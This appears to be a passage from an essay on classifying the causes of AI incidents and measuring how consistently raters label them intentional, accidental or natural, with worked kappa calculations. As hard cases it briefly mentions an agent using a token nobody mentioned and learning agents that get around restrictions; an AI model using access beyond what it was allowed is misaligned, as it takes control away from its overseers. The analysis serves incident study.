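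In the same thread, Jones (2019) dismissed the lists, arguing that learned models are essentially programs, and programs don't always behave as expected. That is true, but it doesn't help anyone choose a repair. Hunter (2019) thought it was too early to treat these failures as just software failures, partly because a system that keeps learning after its release may acquire new faults.

Ladkin (2019) objected that people in AI sometimes confuse "safety" with reliability. He also argued that nobody can measure a probability for cybersecurity risk. He proposed describing an attack as five stages and estimating at each stage how likely the attacker is to reach the next. If he is right, a company can put attacks and accidents in one list but can't rank them all by a single risk figure.

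### Separate labels for entity, intent and timing

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, classified risks that other writers had described. They found 74 documents with frameworks for AI risk and extracted 1,725 risks. They then coded 1,480 of these (86%) on three axes: which entity caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after the AI system's deployment. Most of the rest lacked enough information or didn't fit their definition of a risk. The percentages below refer to the coded risks:

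| Axis | Results | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI 42%, human 38% | 21% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35% | About 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62% | 25% |

"Other" mostly means that the source was unclear or that more than one value applied. Only about 70% of the coded risks have a definite intent, or about 60% of all the risks extracted (0.70 × 0.86). The coders deliberately followed each document's wording and did not guess at intent.

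Slattery and colleagues started from Yampolskiy's four causes and revised them over three rounds. The environment was one of the four, but the new entity axis has no separate value for it. In their article, "other" covers only interactions between humans and AI and unclear causes, so glare from the sun doesn't really fit anywhere. The MIT AI Risk Repository's web page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* has a broader definition that includes "some other reason", which covers glare.

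Here is one plausible way to code five cases:

| Case | Three-way label | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee prints a misleading pattern on a jacket | Intentional | Human | Intentional | After |
| A tired employee mislabels photographs | Accidental | Human | Unintentional | Before |
| Robots put pickers out of work, as the company expected | Accidental | Human | Intentional | After |
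| Glare blinds the classifier | Natural | Other | Other | After |
| An agent uses a token that nobody mentioned | Disputed | AI | Disputed | After |

The two classifications give different answers for the third case. Slattery and colleagues count a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, but the three-way classification requires an aim to do harm, and the company only wanted to save money.

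The last case shows the advantage of separate axes. Two coders might disagree about intent, because the token was a predictable result of the agent's search for data but the developers hadn't expected it. They could still agree that an AI system caused the outcome and that this happened after deployment. With a single label, they would have to choose between "accidental", "natural" and perhaps a fourth class for the system itself, and if they chose differently they would agree on nothing. The eight viewpoints of the dependability scheme have the same advantage.

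Separate axes also give coders more chances to disagree. With the photographs, for example, the mistake happened before deployment but any injury would happen afterwards, so someone who codes the injury rather than the mistake will choose "after".

Nobody knows how often such disagreements happen in the repository, because a single reviewer coded each risk, discussing it with the team where necessary. In a trial, two of the researchers agreed on whether to include 21 of 23 records, but the trial didn't cover judgments about what caused a risk. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether independent users can apply the categories reliably, and they recommend such a test.

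### Inferring causes from news reports

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI. Annotators classifying the causes have a harder job than Slattery and colleagues, because outsiders rarely know what went wrong inside a system. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found that AI developers and users don't report enough such incidents.

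*A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2023) describes a way to infer technical causes. An annotator first identifies the system's goal, which is nearly always clear from the reports. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, works out what technology the system probably used, and considers how that technology tends to fail.

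In one incident, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The system's goal was obviously translation. The reports mentioned that Facebook was moving to neural networks and that Arabic has many dialects. From these details and similar translation failures, the annotators inferred that the causes included limited training data and a bias in the data's distribution.

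Annotators mark each label as "known" if they are nearly certain of it, or "potential" if they think it more likely than not. They also link it to passages in the reports and explain their reasoning. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were "potential". The average incident had 3.78 technical causes, which is a problem for any scheme that allows only one fault per incident.

Pittaras and McGregor give no score for agreement between annotators. They treat disagreement as a sign that an incident is hard to diagnose. This is sensible, but disagreement could equally mean that the categories are vague. Their method might also make labels look more consistent than they are. If the first annotator wrongly blames limited training data for a translation error, later annotators will see that label when they look up similar incidents, and may copy it.

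### Two reviewers and ten incidents

The closest thing to an agreement study is a pilot in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read reports of ten incidents and coded each incident for entity, intent, timing, severity of harm, legal risk level and subject area. They then resolved their differences to reach a consensus.

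The pilot measured agreement on severity and legal risk with a weighted kappa, a score that corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses. A score of 0 means that raters agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two expert reviewers had the same instructions and documents, but they scored only 0.31 on severity ("fair", in the pilot's terms) and 0.56 on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act ("moderate").

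For entity, intent and timing, the pilot counted exact matches across all 30 ratings, with no correction for chance. All eight language models matched the consensus more often than the reviewers had matched each other, but these rates aren't directly comparable. Suppose the reviewers agree on seven of ten labels and settle each of the other three by adopting one reviewer's answer. On average, each reviewer then matches the consensus on (7 + 7 + 3) / 2 = 8.5 labels. A model that matches the consensus on eight labels would score higher than the reviewers' agreement with each other, which is seven, but lower than the average reviewer's match with the consensus.

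Counting the three axes together can also hide disagreements about intent. According to MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Overview*, only 2% of reported incidents fall before deployment. If two people each chose "before" at random 2% of the time and "after" otherwise, they would agree on

0.98² + 0.02² ≈ 0.96

or 96% of incidents without reading any of them. Two reviewers who agreed on timing in all ten incidents but on entity in only seven and on intent in only six would still have 23 matches out of 30, or 77%.

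The MIT AI Risk Repository's incident tracker uses a language model to classify 1,600 incidents, and the model tagged about half of them as intentional. The repository's *Incident Timeline* reports that the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The rise may well be real, because incidents involving systems that generate video, voices or images have also increased sharply, and people often use such systems to deceive. The one-half figure is less certain, because it depends on how the model distinguishes expected from unexpected outcomes.

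Using one model for every incident doesn't solve this. In the pilot, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the highest self-consistency, averaging 94% over repeated runs. But a model that always counts expected side effects as intentional will be perfectly consistent, and its labels will still differ from those of anyone who requires an aim to do harm.

### What a formal ontology adds

An ontology might help by replacing one difficult question with several easier ones. It has classes, such as "fault" and "vulnerability", and relations between them, such as "causes" and "facilitates". A company that records its incidents in this form can also search for every vulnerability that has facilitated both an attack and an accident. The results might include the classifier's sensitivity to small patches of texture, which both a saboteur and a clothing designer could trigger. The company couldn't run that search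 on a list that only labels each incident "intentional" or "accidental".

Software can also check the records against rules. If the ontology requires every threat to have a fault and a vulnerability, the software can flag a record that lacks one. It could label a threat intentional, accidental or natural if the record states whether human action started it and, if so, whether anyone aimed to do harm.

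This shows where two raters disagree, but doesn't resolve the disagreement. Suppose they agree on each question 90% of the time, and agreement on one question is independent of agreement on the other. For an incident that requires both questions, they will agree on both answers only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time.

*A Hybrid Ontology for Identifying Safety Hazards and Security Threats* (Adach) combines an ontology of safety hazards with one of security. The resulting Hazard and Threat Ontology has 17 concepts and 49 relations. Six concepts come from safety, six from security, and five combine terms from both. For example, it treats an "initiator factor" in safety as the same thing as a "vulnerability" in security.

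Adach checked the ontology against standard criteria, such as completeness and the absence of contradictions, and judged that it met them all. She also showed that it could be used to answer 17 "competency questions", which are questions an ontology should let its users answer. One is which countermeasure eliminates a vulnerability, and the answer in her example is "input validation".

She then applied it to a quarry with self-driving electric vehicles. In her scenario, a hacker feeds false data to a vehicle, its battery explodes and an operator is injured. The ontology links the attack to the injury, which a purely safety or purely security analysis might not do. However, Adach's labels for the fire are hard to follow:

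| Part of the scenario | Concept |
|---|---|
| The battery overheats | Threat |
| The battery combusts | Initiator factor / vulnerability |
| The battery unexpectedly goes up in flames | Initiating event / incident |
| The vehicle ignites | Exposure |
| The battery explodes | Hazard / consequence |

Under the three-part definition, combustion would be an event rather than a vulnerability, because it happens to the battery and is not a weakness in it. Combustion is also hard to distinguish from going up in flames. A second analyst with the same scenario would probably fill in the table differently, and none of Adach's tests would reveal this, because they didn't involve independent users.

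*Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) presents something less formal, a metamodel, which is a diagram of the kinds of thing in machine learning security and how they are related. One part covers assets and their vulnerabilities, a second covers attackers, and a third covers attacks, defences and ways to assess robustness. An engineer can start with an asset such as the training data, find the attacks that could reach it, and look for defences against them.

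Xiong and colleagues demonstrated their metamodel on a generic machine learning system, for which they drew up security objectives, attack trees and defences. They didn't test it on a particular product or compare different analysts' results. They call the metamodel preliminary and leave a full ontology to future work. Its threats all come from adversaries, as most do in ETSI's definition, so it can't help people separate intentional threats from accidental or natural ones.

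### Measuring agreement on the three classes

No published study seems to have measured how well people agree on the intentional, accidental and natural classes. The existing evidence supports only the weaker claim that lists of causes help people notice problems they would otherwise overlook. Microsoft's engineers can use its lists as a checklist even if they disagree about how to classify a foggy image. Consistency matters much more to someone who counts incidents by class or compares one year with another.

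Testing whether people agree would take fairly few resources. Several raters would independently classify the same incidents, using the same reports and written definitions. The raters should include dependability researchers, security specialists and system safety engineers, since these groups use the words differently. The incidents should include hard cases, such as lane closures and learning agents that get around restrictions.

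Suppose two raters classify 20 incidents as follows:

| | B: intentional | B: accidental | B: natural | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: intentional** | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| **A: accidental** | 1 | 7 | 2 | 10 |
| **A: natural** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | 6 | 10 | 4 | 20 |

They agree on 5 + 7 + 2 = 14 incidents, or 70%. To correct for chance, one can use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

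where p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater had handed out the same number of each label at random. Here

pₑ = (6/20)² + (10/20)² + (4/20)² = 0.38

so κ = (0.70 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.52. On the scale in the MIT pilot, that is moderate agreement.

Four of the six disagreements are over whether an incident was "accidental" or "natural". If the raters merged these two classes, as Microsoft did, they would agree on 18 of 20 incidents and κ would rise to about 0.76. But the company would no longer know how many incidents came from the weather and how many from its own mistakes.

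Twenty incidents are too few for a firm conclusion. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the first kappa runs from 0.19 to 0.84, which spans slight to almost perfect agreement. With 200 incidents in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between 0.41 and 0.62.

The researchers could give half the raters only the three short definitions. The other half would also get a rule about how far back to look for human causes, and would answer separately whether a person acted and whether that person meant to do harm. If the second group had a much higher kappa, the problem would lie mostly in the instructions, which are easy to change. If both groups disagreed equally often about lane closures and learning agents, better instructions of this kind would probably not be enough.

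The study should also ask every rater which repair to try first. Two raters might agree that glare is natural, but one might want to hang blinds and the other to retrain the classifier. If raters who choose the same label are no more likely to choose the same repair than raters who choose different labels, the label won't help an engineer decide what to fix, though it may still be useful for statistics.
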